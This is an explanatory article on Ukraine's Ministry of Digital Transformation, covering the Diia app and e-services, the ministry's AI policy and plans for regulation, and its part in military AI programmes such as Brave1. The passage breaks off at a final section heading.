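# Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and its turn toward AI

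## Why the ministry was founded and what the "state in a smartphone" meant

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, Mintsyfra in Ukrainian, moves public services online and sets policy on digital technology. It dates from 29 August 2019, when the government of Prime Minister Oleksiy Honcharuk took office with Mykhailo Fedorov, then aged 28, as the first digital minister. Its best-known product is Diia, a mobile app and web portal where Ukrainians keep official documents and apply for public services. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a side interest in the early years, handled by a committee of unpaid expert advisers, but has since become one of the ministry's main tasks. In August 2026, the current minister, Oksana Ferchuk, named AI-based public services as one of her five goals, according to the Verkhovna Rada's *Стенограма засідання Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань цифрової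 трансформації* (2026), a transcript from its digital committee.

The ministry started from the idea of a "state in a smartphone", which Volodymyr Zelensky had used as a slogan in his 2019 presidential campaign.

### From a campaign team to a ministry

Fedorov came from online advertising. According to a biography on an OECD website, he founded a digital agency at 22 and took over the digital side of Zelensky's campaign in December 2018. *The digitisation of Ukraine* (2021), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies eastern Europe, describes him as one of the people most responsible for the victory. In May 2019 the new president made him an outside adviser.

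Zelensky set out his reasons that month in a speech to the IT industry. He argued that digital technology cost far less than maintaining a bureaucracy, and that Ukraine trailed Kazakhstan, Belarus and Russia in the United Nations' 2018 data on electronic government (President of Ukraine, *I dream about a state in a smartphone*, 2019). He also wanted citizens to use their phones on the way to work to follow draft laws, change them, and see how to recall the people they had elected. The targets that the government adopted in the autumn include few of these political ideas and concern services, internet access and skills.

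The ministry replaced the State Agency for E-Governance on 2 September 2019, according to the European Commission's *Digital Public Administration factsheet 2021 Ukraine* (2021). The agency was five years old and, in OSW's judgement, underfunded and not very successful. OSW says the government created the new ministry especially for Fedorov. He chose his own staff and built the organisation almost from nothing, which in OSW's view spared him the habits of older ministries. He was also a deputy prime minister, which mattered because nearly all the services he meant to change belonged to other public bodies.

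### What the phrase promised

In September 2019 the slogan was given three verifiable goals. Every public service was to be available online by 2024, up from the 90% goal that the news agency UNIAN had reported in June. The state would grant 20% of services automatically, with no official involved. People would fill in a single online form to receive all the services connected with a "life situation", such as having a child or starting a business.

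The ministry's other targets for 2024 were to bring high-speed internet to 95% of settlements, their social facilities and the transport network, to teach digital skills to six million people, and to have IT make up 10% of the country's GDP. The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's five-year plan, *Програма діяльності Кабінету Міністрів України* (2019), set a stricter internet goal of at least 30 megabits per second in every settlement and on every international road. It also called for 60% of Ukrainians to be using online services. The ministry's goals in the plan do not include the targets of 20% automatic services or 10% of GDP from IT.

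The cabinet also required the ministry to first list every service the state provides, then abolish those that better registers would make unnecessary (mostly issuing certificates), and only then redesign the rest and put them online.

### One birth, ten services

That order of work distinguishes the idea from putting paper forms on a website. An online form saves the applicant a trip to collect it, but the applicant must still attach certificates from other offices, and an official must still check them.

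The first big test was eMalyatko, a service for parents of newborns. Parents had previously needed 37 documents and 11 visits to obtain ten birth-related services, according to *One e-Statement instead of 37 documents and zero visits to authorities* (President of Ukraine, 2019). eMalyatko was meant to let them apply for all ten from the maternity hospital, with one electronic application and no visits. Zelensky's office compared this with Serbia and Canada, which had combined five such services, and with Australia and New Zealand, which had combined three.

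The saving comes from having the state, rather than the citizen, move information between offices. To register a child and pay a benefit, the state needs facts it mostly holds already, such as who the parents are and whether they are married. Previously, parents collected these facts on paper and carried them from office to office. In the new design, they identify themselves and fill in one application through Diia. The computer system that handles the application then requests the records it needs through Trembita, the state's system for exchanging data between government registers. Each register returns the relevant record and keeps the original. The completed application then goes to the separate bodies that register the birth and pay the benefit. According to OSW, Diia stores no personal information itself and only links the registers.

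Data exchange needed a supporting law because officials who are still allowed to demand paper certificates often do. In August 2021, Zelensky signed a law that bars officials from asking for a paper copy of any document already in a state register. That month, digital passports in Diia also gained the same legal force inside Ukraine as printed ones.

The president had ordered that eMalyatko be running by 1 January 2020, but progress was slower. According to a Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine report from later that year, *100 днів роботи Уряду надзвичайної ситуації*, parents could use the full package in 31 localities.

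Online services are not always automatic. Registering as a sole trader came close. Fedorov wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's digital revolution is gaining momentum* (2021) that it took ten minutes to fill in the application and seconds to start the business. Other services still rely on officials. Ferchuk's team told parliament in August 2026 that staff at local service centres and the Ministry of Justice process applications that citizens submit through the Diia portal.

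### Other ministries' registers, other countries' money

Diia could offer only what the registers behind it contained. Fedorov counted about 200 registers, many with duplicate or incomplete entries, and some in private hands. OSW gives the example of the register for seafarers' permits. Ukraine's security service estimated that bribes there came to 150 million US dollars a year before it seized the register in July 2021. By March 2021, more than a year after the app's launch, the portal's personal account drew on nine registers.

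The ministry also placed chief digital transformation officers in other institutions. From 2020, every central ministry, regional administration and city of more than 100,000 people was to have one. In the ministries, these officers held the rank of deputy minister, so that a senior official in the health ministry, for example, had digitisation as a main duty.

Fedorov and Honcharuk soon disagreed publicly about funding. On 5 November 2019 Fedorov wrote that the state budget had no money for the "state in a smartphone". Honcharuk replied the next day that the ministry had its own budget and that every other ministry had planned spending on digitisation, so there was enough to launch the project in 2020. Both may have been right, because the other ministries had money for digitisation but Fedorov did not control it.

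Foreign donors filled much of the gap, and they were involved before the ministry existed. In late May 2019 Fedorov discussed electronic services with American, Swiss and Estonian aid projects (President of Ukraine, 2019). In June he presented the concept to donors including the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the European Union (President of Ukraine, *Digital economy is a priority for the President and our team*, 2019). Grants from the United States, Britain and Switzerland paid for the first version of Diia. Swiss, Canadian, Estonian and EU projects supported eMalyatko.

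Diia continued to depend on foreign aid. *Digitalization of administrative services* (2025), a state audit by Ukraine's Accounting Chamber covering 2022 to mid-2024, found that the ministry had justified its requests for Diia's funding but had not received the full amount. Foreign aid, including software and encryption equipment worth more than 120 million hryvnias, kept the shortfall from doing much damage.

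When the United States closed USAID in July 2025, the ministry lost part of the donor support that its auditors had just described as important. It was less dependent on that support than it had been in 2019. Its total spending had risen from 727 million hryvnias in 2023 to 2.56 billion in 2024, according to the ministry's *Інформація про досягнення запланованої мети, завдань та результативних показників бюджетних програм*, although those figures cover the whole ministry and not only Diia. The European donors remained, and Diia kept adding users after the closure.

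### Many users, fewer services

The Diia app opened in February 2020, and the COVID-19 pandemic soon gave people a reason to avoid offices and, later, a vaccination certificate to carry. OSW doubts that digitisation would have moved nearly so fast without the pandemic. Diia had nearly 8 million users across its app and website in spring 2021 and about 11 million that autumn. By October 2025 it had 23 million, a figure Fedorov repeated in November (Babaiev, 2025, *Ukraine to roll out more digital services for citizens in 2026*). Ferchuk put it at 24 million in August 2026. Ukrinform's *Nearly 60% of Ukrainians use digital government services, most often through Diia* (2026) reports a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology survey which found that 59% of people used electronic government services in 2025. This nearly met the cabinet's target for use, a year late.

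The ministry did much worse on its promise to put every service online. InternetUA's *Від військових сервісів до ШІ* (2026) reports the ministry's estimate that fewer than half of public services had gone digital. The report covers an August 2026 interview in which Ferchuk set out the ministry's new priorities to DOU, a website for Ukraine's IT workers. The deadline had been slipping for years. In a 2021 article that called the long-term objectives unchanged, Fedorov wrote of reaching 100% by 2025. The ministry's work plan for 2024, *План роботи Міністерства цифрової трансформації України на 2024 рік* (2024), gives the deadline as 2026.

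Part of the trouble is that nobody had settled which services the 100% covered. State auditors found two government strategies in force at once. One set a target of 200 services on Diia by 2024. The other required all administrative services, more than two thousand, to be online by the same year, which the auditors called unrealistic. The ministry could therefore report 209 services against a planned 210 and appear on schedule, although Diia offered only about a tenth of all administrative services. Ferchuk's "fewer than half" must be based on a different count, perhaps one that includes services on other agencies' websites.

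In March 2026 the ministry asked public bodies across the country which services they provided. Nearly 15,000 of them reported about 270,000 services, compared with around 2,600 in the official register, according to Ukrinform's *Nearly 270,000 public services identified in Ukraine* (2026). Many of the extra entries are surely duplicates, because different communities give the same service different names and ask for different papers. Even with duplicates, this was the inventory that the 2019 programme had planned as its first step.

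Automatic services are the hardest to find in the record. In 2026 Ferchuk described a version of Diia that would offer people services based on what the state already knows about them, such as that they are students. She said the ministry had not yet assessed how the public would respond. Even this would fall short of the 2019 idea, because Diia would offer people a benefit rather than grant it automatically.

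Progress toward the targets for skills and internet access was uneven. The ministry's first survey found that 53% of people had less than basic digital skills, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The ministry's learning platform had 2.7 million users by December 2025, fewer than half of the six million people it had aimed to reach by 2024, though the plan also included in-person courses. An audit in December 2020 found that more than 15,000 villages, home to 3.2 million people, had no fibre-optic cable. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, keeping existing networks running became a separate task.

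The auditors cite international experts' estimates that this work brought an economic gain of 59.7 billion hryvnias for 2022 to 2024 and a further 6.5 billion from reduced corruption. They criticised the ministry for having no method of its own to calculate these gains and for measuring user satisfaction, which stood at 79% for the app, without an approved method.

### Leaks, attacks and the missing database

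Putting so many documents in one app raises the fear that they could all be stolen at once. In May 2020, data from 26 million driving licences appeared openly online. The government denied any connection with Diia. Critics were still worried, citing Ukraine's weak data-protection law and security measures that they said the app still lacked.

The ministry usually replies that there is no single database to steal, because Diia only displays data from separate registers. It offered a million hryvnias to anyone who could break into the system, and by the summer of 2021 nobody had claimed the money. The state auditors later noted that Diia's portal and app had security certificates from the state communications service, and that its security management met an international standard.

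Because Diia does not store the country's records, a thief who broke into it would not find them there. This does little to protect the registers, which Diia's certificates do not cover, and a citizen's licence data could still leak from them. Diia also depends on the registers to work. In December 2024 a cyberattack that Ukrainian officials blamed on Russia put the Ministry of Justice's registers out of action for weeks, and Diia services that relied on them went down too.

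Scattering records across registries limits how much data a single theft can yield, but it also makes it harder for the state to know who is entitled to what. Roman Lansky, who runs Strimco, a contractor that builds government systems, complains in dev.ua's *There are a lot of problems with registries, especially basic ones* that Ukraine has no single place with information about everyone in the country.

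### Why Fedorov's access to the president mattered

Fedorov's ministry could write an app by itself, but it could not make another ministry open a register or give up a certificate that kept its offices busy. Many officials resisted, though Fedorov put it more politely in 2021, recalling that they "did not immediately appreciate the full implications of digitization". Zelensky had expected resistance. UATV's *Zelensky Holds Meeting on ‘A State in a Smartphone’ Concept* (2019) reports that at the June 2019 meeting he guaranteed political will and promised to speak personally to civil servants who resisted.

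In July 2026, Ekonomichna Pravda's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри?* attributed much of the ministry's influence to Fedorov's political weight and his direct line to the president. Fedorov had often said that much of the work would have been impossible without Zelensky's support. His career also suggests he had political weight. He was one of the few ministers to keep their posts after Honcharuk's government fell in 2020, he added innovation, education and science to his duties in March 2023, and he became first deputy prime minister in July 2025.

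In 2021, OSW gave more of the credit to his talent and to the freedom of building a ministry from scratch. The two explanations are compatible, since the president gave him that freedom. But they have different implications for a successor, who would inherit the staff and the app but not necessarily the same access to the president.

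## AI as an industry to promote and regulate

The ministry first treated AI as a branch of the IT industry that the state should help to grow, and only later as a tool for running the government. On 21 December 2019, less than four months after opening, the ministry ordered the creation of an Expert Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence (the AI committee). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology entrepreneur, chaired it without pay.

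### A concept and a small budget

The committee's main early work was the 2020 AI Concept, the government's first policy document on AI. The ministry published a draft on 21 May 2020, according to *AI Strategies in Ukraine*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, and the cabinet approved the final text on 2 December. The case made for it was commercial. Ukrinform's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence development plan until 2030* quotes the claim that Ukraine had more AI development companies than any other country in Eastern Europe, with almost 150 experienced suppliers at the start of 2020.

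The Concept defined AI as an organised set of information technologies that can perform complex tasks using scientific methods and algorithms, build their own knowledge bases and decision models, and work out how to reach the goals set for them. This describes something companies develop, but gives a regulator little to work with because it leaves out who supplies a system, who uses it and whom it affects. The ministry kept this definition in its 2026 draft AI Strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, but added a definition of an "AI system" very close to the one in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Such a system works with some autonomy and turns inputs into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings.

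The Concept had nine priority fields: education, science, the economy, cybersecurity, information security, defence, public administration, law and ethics, and justice. Government was therefore one of several intended users of AI from the start.

The ministry requested only 14.39 million hryvnias for AI for 2021–2023, about half a million US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. That three-year sum is about 2% of what the ministry spent in 2023 alone. AI was also not among the ministry's main targets for 2024.

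Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, agreed to support the ministry and the committee. A notice about the partnership mentions plans for AI laboratories in several regions and for bringing AI into the justice system.

The cabinet had given the ministry three months to write an action plan, but approved one only in May 2021, covering the years to 2024. The clearest results are the documents on regulation that the ministry published in 2023 and 2024, which it describes as carrying out the Concept's first tasks. Other results are hard to measure because, six years after the Concept, the ministry cannot say how much AI the state uses. It has no 2026 baseline for many indicators in the draft AI Strategy, including the number of defence AI projects under way and the share of government AI systems that come with public information about how they work.

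### Who was in charge

Another state body, the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Problems, which belongs to the education ministry and the National Academy of Sciences, drafted its own AI strategy, *Національна стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні 2021-2030* (2021). The draft's title page has a space for a presidential decree, which would carry more weight than the cabinet order that approved the ministry's Concept. Its short list of abbreviations includes terms for drones, decision-support systems and the Russian Federation, so the institute was evidently thinking about security before the full-scale invasion.

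The institute's draft strategy, which came from a different part of the government than the concept, was never adopted. A year later, *Щодо проєкту стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на 2022–2030 рр* (Shevchenko, Bilokobylskyi and Vakulenko, 2022) still presented it as a draft, with the starting date moved to 2022.

In April 2024 the cabinet made a third body, the Ministry for Strategic Industries, responsible for a state programme on AI in priority sectors of the economy until 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt approves concept of state program on use of AI* (2024). The digital ministry did not run the programme, but the Ministry for Strategic Industries' paper on the subject cites the 2020 AI Concept and uses the same definition of AI.

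The digital ministry formally became the lead body on AI only in 2025. On 6 April it announced that a new government resolution made it responsible "from now on" for policy on AI, robotics and semiconductors (Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Government expands Ministry of Digital powers*, 2025). Digital State UA's *Ukraine Advances Toward AI and Chip Policy* adds that the mandate covers both shaping and carrying out policy, and includes defence technology. The ministry had therefore worked on AI for more than five years without an explicit legal mandate to lead on it, writing concepts, advising companies and representing Ukraine abroad.

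The committee continued after its first chair's term ended. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI Committee* page lists Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University as chair and Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics, as co-chair and head of the subgroup on regulation. Other subgroups cover education, public administration, and defence and security. The members include company managers, academics, and lawyers from two civil-society organisations, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law.

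### Voluntary rules first

The ministry presented a roadmap for regulating AI in October 2023 and a longer White Paper in June 2024. Both prepare Ukraine for the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Under the ministry's plan, companies first prepare using voluntary tools, and parliament then brings Ukrainian law fully into line with the Act between 2027 and 2030.

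One of these tools is a regulatory sandbox, in which developers have their products checked against requirements before they become binding. Developers submitted 90 products in the first year, and 15 passed an audit by a pool of 23 experts, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. The ministry wants 200 projects to have taken part by 2030.

Leading companies have also signed a voluntary code of conduct. The 2020 draft had already promised an ethics code based on European experience. Fourteen companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and Uklon, later founded an organisation for the ethical use of AI. The ministry has also published recommendations for groups such as civil servants, lawyers, teachers and journalists.

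The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, supplied another tool, HUDERIA, which is used to assess how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study where and how the system will be used, consult the people it may affect, grade the risks and plan how to reduce them. The ministry has held workshops on HUDERIA and reports that several public institutions have applied it. It plans to put a partly automated version on its website for developers to use voluntarily.

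### The argument for waiting

The ministry's case for delaying binding rules starts from Ukraine's bid to join the EU. Members must apply the AI Act, so Ukraine has little say over the content of its future law but can choose the timing. Companies that sell to EU customers must follow the Act regardless of Ukrainian law. European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) puts the Ukrainian AI market at nearly 420 million US dollars in 2025, with more than 240 companies, and notes that a significant share of the sector exports or plans to. These exporters' EU obligations weaken the case for delay as much as they support it, because delaying a Ukrainian law mainly relieves companies that sell at home and to the Ukrainian state.

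The ministry also argues that the state could not enforce such a law yet. Ukraine has not adopted the national technical standards needed to certify high-risk systems, and its public bodies lack staff who can supervise them. If a law required certificates now, nobody could issue them, and useful systems would be held up. This is the ministry's most convincing argument, but the ministry partly controls how quickly Ukraine adopts the standards, and its target is only ten by 2028.

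Regulation could also slow companies down. Only 4.6% of businesses reported using any AI in 2025, according to state statistics service figures cited in the ministry's draft AI Strategy. The ministry fears that Ukraine will lose competitiveness and military strength if AI spreads too slowly, and it describes its approach as managing risks rather than avoiding them. But it also lists uncertainty about future EU-related requirements among the things that hold small businesses back, and waiting to regulate prolongs that uncertainty.

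Finally, the ministry expects companies and officials to learn from voluntary practice what the law will later require of them. Companies in the sandbox may well learn this. But fifteen audited products are few for a whole industry, and the developers who volunteer for an audit are probably not the ones who most need it.

Lawyers also question how people are protected in the meantime. *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, a law article, describes the rules in force in early 2026 as fragmented. There was no specific AI law, so general civil, information and administrative law applied. CMS had found in its earlier guide that Ukrainian law had no developed approach to human oversight of AI, the safety of AI products or AI in the public sector. If an algorithm wrongly refused someone a benefit, they could still complain under the general rules, but they would first have to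 find out that an algorithm was involved, and a voluntary code does not oblige the office to tell them.

The ministry names opaque systems, biased data, discrimination and mistaken automated decisions as growing risks of AI. It also cites a September 2025 survey in which about 40% of respondents expected AI to improve public administration. Opposition to its use in the courts was high, although justice had been one of the Concept's nine priority fields.

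Civil-society groups can press these points through the AI committee and the group now preparing the AI law. They did not use the June 2026 public consultation on the draft AI Strategy. The ministry's report records comments from only one participant, the telecoms association TELAS. The ministry agreed that a future regulator should not duplicate other bodies' powers, but refused to add a sentence warning that state platforms must not monopolise the market, saying competition law already covers this.

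### Defence gets separate treatment

Some critics think EU rules would restrict Ukraine too much. In August 2026 the business news site Status reported an expert's view that the EU wrote its rules for peaceful uses of AI without considering the demands of war.

The objection largely doesn't apply to weapons, because the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ukraine could adopt the whole Act without restricting drones at the front. The objection is stronger for technology with both military and civilian uses. A company that sold the same image-recognition system to the army and to a city police force would still have to comply with the Act for the police sale.

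The Ukrainian documents have always treated defence separately, without settling which rules should apply to it. The draft Concept of 2020 called for specific attention to, and possibly regulation of, AI in cybersecurity and national defence. The AI committee issued defence recommendations in 2023. In the draft AI Strategy, the ministry proposes a national classification of AI systems by risk, based on the EU's but adapted to martial law, with separate provisions for defence and security systems. It also plans a working group on ethics and law, and training for commanders and operators. The ministry has not yet said what the separate provisions will contain, so they could be stricter than the civilian rules or much looser.

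### A law without a date, a supervisor without a budget

In late 2026 Ukraine had neither an AI law nor an independent AI supervisor, though it had formally committed to a law. The European Commission made harmonised AI rules one of its accession conditions in March 2026, and a national programme for adapting Ukrainian law to the EU's, approved in April, provides for a separate AI law, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). A draft AI law that borrows much of the EU AI Act's vocabulary appeared online in May, and a working group of more than 100 people, including members of parliament, officials and outside experts, first met in June.

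At that point the ministry was giving two accounts of the law's timing. It told dev.ua that Ukraine was "ready for clear legislative rules" and that the group would develop the law during 2026. In the draft strategy published the same month, it reserved 2026–2028 for voluntary tools and scheduled the law to take effect in 2028–2030. The two accounts are compatible if the group finishes a bill quickly and parliament gives companies a long time to prepare, but the law would then not yet protect a person harmed by an AI system in 2027.

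The EU agreed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, Ekonomichna Pravda reported. Ukraine's later stage would therefore begin only shortly after those rules took effect, which makes its delay look less unusual.

The planned supervisor, a Single Digital Regulator, is further off. It would check AI products on the market, among other duties, and the ministry accepts that EU law requires such a body to be independent. Until it starts work, the ministry and its AI centre are coordinating preparations. For now, the ministry promotes AI, builds government services with it and encourages good behaviour by others, but no separate authority checks the ministry's own systems.

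Funding is also a problem. The ministry writes in its draft AI Strategy that the regulator will need funds and experts, but in the explanatory note it states that the strategy requires no additional money from the budget. Existing funds or foreign aid might cover a small office, but they seem unlikely to cover an authority able to inspect a market that the ministry hopes will have a thousand AI companies by 2030.

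Ukraine has also yet to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which it signed on 15 May 2025. If parliament ratifies it, the convention will bind Ukraine to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, though it does not cover national defence. The convention goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement by governments on AI safety that Ukraine signed in November 2023. In December 2026 Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers announced that AI had become an official priority in the Council of Europe's action plan for Ukraine for 2027–2030.

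### What a better rank can show

The ministry points to international rankings as evidence of progress. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI, and it placed Ukraine 57th in 2020, 54th in 2024 and 41st in 2025.

Ukraine's small rise between 2020 and 2024 is slightly better than it looks, because the index grew from 172 countries to 188. The larger rise of 13 places the following year coincided with the ministry's new mandate and a busy period of policy-making. But a country's rank also changes when other countries advance or the compilers change their indicators, so it cannot show how much of the gain the ministry caused.

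The index measures conditions for using AI, such as policies, skills, data and infrastructure, so a government can score well on policies that have not yet changed anything. The ministry concludes from the international comparisons that Ukraine does relatively well on governance and ethics, but worse on infrastructure, innovation and the use of AI by private companies. These weaknesses matter because the policy began as a way to help an industry.

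The 2020 AI Concept was still in force in December 2025, when the OECD's *Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed it as active. The order approving the new strategy would repeal it.

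## The ministry at war and its work on military AI

The ministry first responded to Russia's full-scale invasion of 24 February 2022 by leading a campaign to get help from technology companies and volunteers. It later began working on two uses of AI, analysing data for people and letting drones do part of a mission by themselves, and shared this work with the Ministry of Defence, the armed forces and private companies. Accounts of the war often conflate these uses of AI with the earlier campaign, which did not involve AI.

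### Open letters, Starlink and the IT Army

On 25 February Fedorov publicly asked Apple to stop supplying Russia and to block its App Store there. Apple stopped selling its products in Russia on 1 March but left the store open. Sanctions and public anger were also driving companies out of Russia, so it is unclear how much his letters contributed.

On 26 February Fedorov asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX. Musk switched it on within hours, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Also on 26 February, Fedorov announced the IT Army, a group of volunteers who coordinated attacks on Russian websites over the messaging service Telegram.

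The ministry also put Diia to military use. In March 2022 it opened eVorog, a chatbot through which people reported Russian troops. Users had to prove their identity with Diia, which helped keep out false reports. The armed forces could combine these messages with other intelligence. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a November 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes Delta as the main system for doing so. Delta combines information from drones, satellites, scouts and informants who write through government apps and chatbots.

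A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka, not the Ministry of Digital Transformation, started Delta in 2016 and handed it to the Ministry of Defence in 2023. Delta had no AI at first, but it digitized battlefield information that could later be used to train AI.

### Who dealt with Clearview AI and Palantir

Several Ukrainian bodies dealt with foreign AI suppliers. The chief executive of Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, said that the Ministry of Defence began using its software on 12 March 2022. The digital ministry had said it was considering offers like Clearview's, and later that month Fedorov confirmed that Ukraine was using the software to identify dead Russian soldiers and find their relatives on social media. By late 2023, officials at 18 Ukrainian agencies were using it. The digital ministry seems to have acted more as a go-between and spokesman than as the main customer.

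Palantir, an American company whose software combines and analyses large amounts of data, had closer ties with the digital ministry. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelensky and Fedorov in Kyiv in June 2022. Sampson writes in *The Algorithmic Bargain* that Palantir first worked free of charge and has since become deeply embedded in Ukraine's military AI. The Insider, an investigative news site, lists the ministries of digital transformation, education, economy and defence as Palantir's Ukrainian partners. Much of the civilian ministries' work with Palantir concerned reconstruction and mine clearance.

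### Brave1, from application to purchase

The ministry's work on drones began in July 2022, when it and the General Staff launched the Army of Drones, which used donations to buy drones and train pilots. Fedorov's duties widened in March 2023, giving him a stronger claim to coordinate technology across the government. A month later, the digital ministry founded Brave1 with the ministries of defence, economy and strategic industries, the General Staff and the National Security and Defence Council.

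A developer applies on Brave1's website, and defence specialists judge whether the armed forces need the product and whether it could work. Brave1 helps promising teams test their products with the military, and the teams can compete for grants. A grant does not commit anyone to buy the product. Before state agencies and military units can order it, the Ministry of Defence normally has to codify it, which means checking its documents and test results and giving it a stock number. Since 2025, units have also been able to choose products on an online marketplace, Brave1 Market.

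This arrangement suits a government that, CSIS found, has mostly adopted commercial AI rather than building its own. One weakness, which CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* examines, is that rapid innovation by many small suppliers may not last unless the Ministry of Defence can also standardise products and buy them in large numbers. A grant programme can produce more prototypes without solving this problem.

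Ferchuk wrote in a November 2026 column for RBC-Ukraine that Brave1 had financed 116 new grants worth over 963 million hryvnias in her first 100 days, or about 8.3 million each. The total is about 67 times what the ministry had requested for AI for all of 2021–2023, without adjusting for inflation.

It is unclear how much of the money went to AI. Ferchuk gave no figure, and her examples were radars and air-to-air missiles. In the same period, she reported, 421 companies joined Diia.City, the ministry's special legal and tax regime for technology firms, including 78 defence developers and 17 AI companies. These figures are little help in estimating the AI share of the grants, because a drone maker may use AI without being counted as an AI company.

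### What the AI committee recommended

The AI committee turned to defence in August 2023. In Ukraine's expert advisory committee on AI's *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023), a working group of 15 under Vitaliy Goncharuk proposed where to direct public and private investment over the next one to three years. It chose five areas of application:

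- drones and ground robots, including navigation without GPS and recognition of enemy equipment
- disinformation, including the detection of coordinated bots
- logistics, such as forecasting repairs and supply needs
- finding and clearing mines
- cybersecurity and the protection of communications

The group also wanted shared infrastructure, including training datasets, simulations and face-recognition systems. It asked the state to simplify component imports, give developers easier access to battlefield data, and let Ukrainian and foreign companies test products at the front. It said Russia had announced investments of more than a billion US dollars in AI, and warned that without similar investment and good management, Ukraine would find it very hard to compete in two or three years.

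That period has passed, and the warning has partly come true. Executives told CSIS in 2024 that Ukraine's technological lead was shrinking. Russian forces had once needed a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology, but by then they sometimes needed only two or three days.

The state acted slowly on some of the advice. The Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies train AI on military data, opened on 20 January 2026, according to Sampson. The committee had also asked for dedicated grants or new bodies to carry out the work immediately. Three years later, the ministry still lists a special funding programme for defence AI among the expected results of its draft AI Strategy. The committee made no recommendation about human control or responsibility for mistakes.

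### How much AI reached the front

Official accounts suggest that military AI is widely used. The ministry writes in its draft AI Strategy that Ukraine has developed and deployed AI in combat since 2022 for drones, satellite and map data analysis, cyber defence and logistics. The Odessa Journal's *From battlefield to algorithms* reports more than 200 companies producing drones with AI, more than 300 developments on Brave1, and over 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front.

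Independent studies describe a more limited role for AI. In late 2024, CSIS found that AI was largely experimental and mostly supplied people with information, and that nobody was using it fully autonomously on the battlefield. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports significant progress in partial autonomy, especially for aircraft, but still treats fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. In June 2026, drones were "still mostly flown by pilots", according to the Reuters report *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026).

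Both accounts can be true, because a count of systems does not measure how many units use each one or for how much of a mission. Seventy products could be in service while most pilots fly without them.

Even limited AI can matter a great deal. Kirichenko (2025) puts the accuracy of small attack drones at 30–50% without AI and about 80% with it. If that holds across the front, AI assistance has saved many drones even though a person still directs them. Drones also appear to be relying less on operators. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, headlined a report on AI at the front "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* concludes that no country has fielded a drone that can plan and carry out a whole mission alone, and that Russia has come closest.

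The ministry takes one of its best examples from a study by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's office in Ukraine, which found that the country intercepted about 80–90% of air threats in heavily defended areas. The ministry cautions that AI alone did not produce this result, which also depended on sensors and on adapting quickly.

### The Ministry of Defence takes over

In January 2026 Fedorov moved to the Ministry of Defence, and much of the military AI work went with him. *Defence Ministry launches A1 Defense AI Center to accelerate AI use* (Levytska, 2026) reports that he announced a Defence AI Center called A1 on 17 March. It was to be the first of several centres, each for one area of modern warfare. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches first AI center of excellence* lists A1's tasks as analysing combat data, forecasting enemy actions, and developing autonomous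 systems and new command tools. Britain backed the team with £500,000, according to RBC-Ukraine, a small sum next to Brave1's grants.

A1's leaders came from the digital ministry, where Danylo Tsvok had been chief AI officer and Dmytro Ovcharenko technical head for AI, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defense AI Center “A1”*. Both had run the digital ministry's AI centre and worked on both defence projects and Diia.AI, the state's AI assistant. Ferchuk moved from the Ministry of Defence to the digital ministry. She told Ekonomichna Pravda that she had joined the Ministry of Defence in 2022 and had not planned to leave it.

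A1 develops AI and introduces it into the forces. The digital ministry keeps Brave1, which finances developers, and writes national AI policy. A1 is testing SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data and automates headquarters tasks, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. Tsvok told Hunder that his longer-term goal is a single system that recommends decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command.

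On paper the boundary is less clear, because the digital ministry's 2025 mandate on AI includes defence technology. In the draft AI Strategy, the ministry aims to have 50 defence AI projects under way by 2028 and 100 by 2030. It also aims to cut the time from a confirmed military need to a working AI system to under 12 weeks, and then to under eight. Most of this depends on the Ministry of Defence and the General Staff, which the digital ministry cannot command.

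The two sides have also built similar services for sharing data, the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs. In Avengers Labs, companies train AI on 5 million frames of combat footage. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Ukraine agreed in September 2026 to admit up to 12 British companies. Denmark joined in November, when the two countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent on AI and data, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

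### Does defence lift civilian AI?

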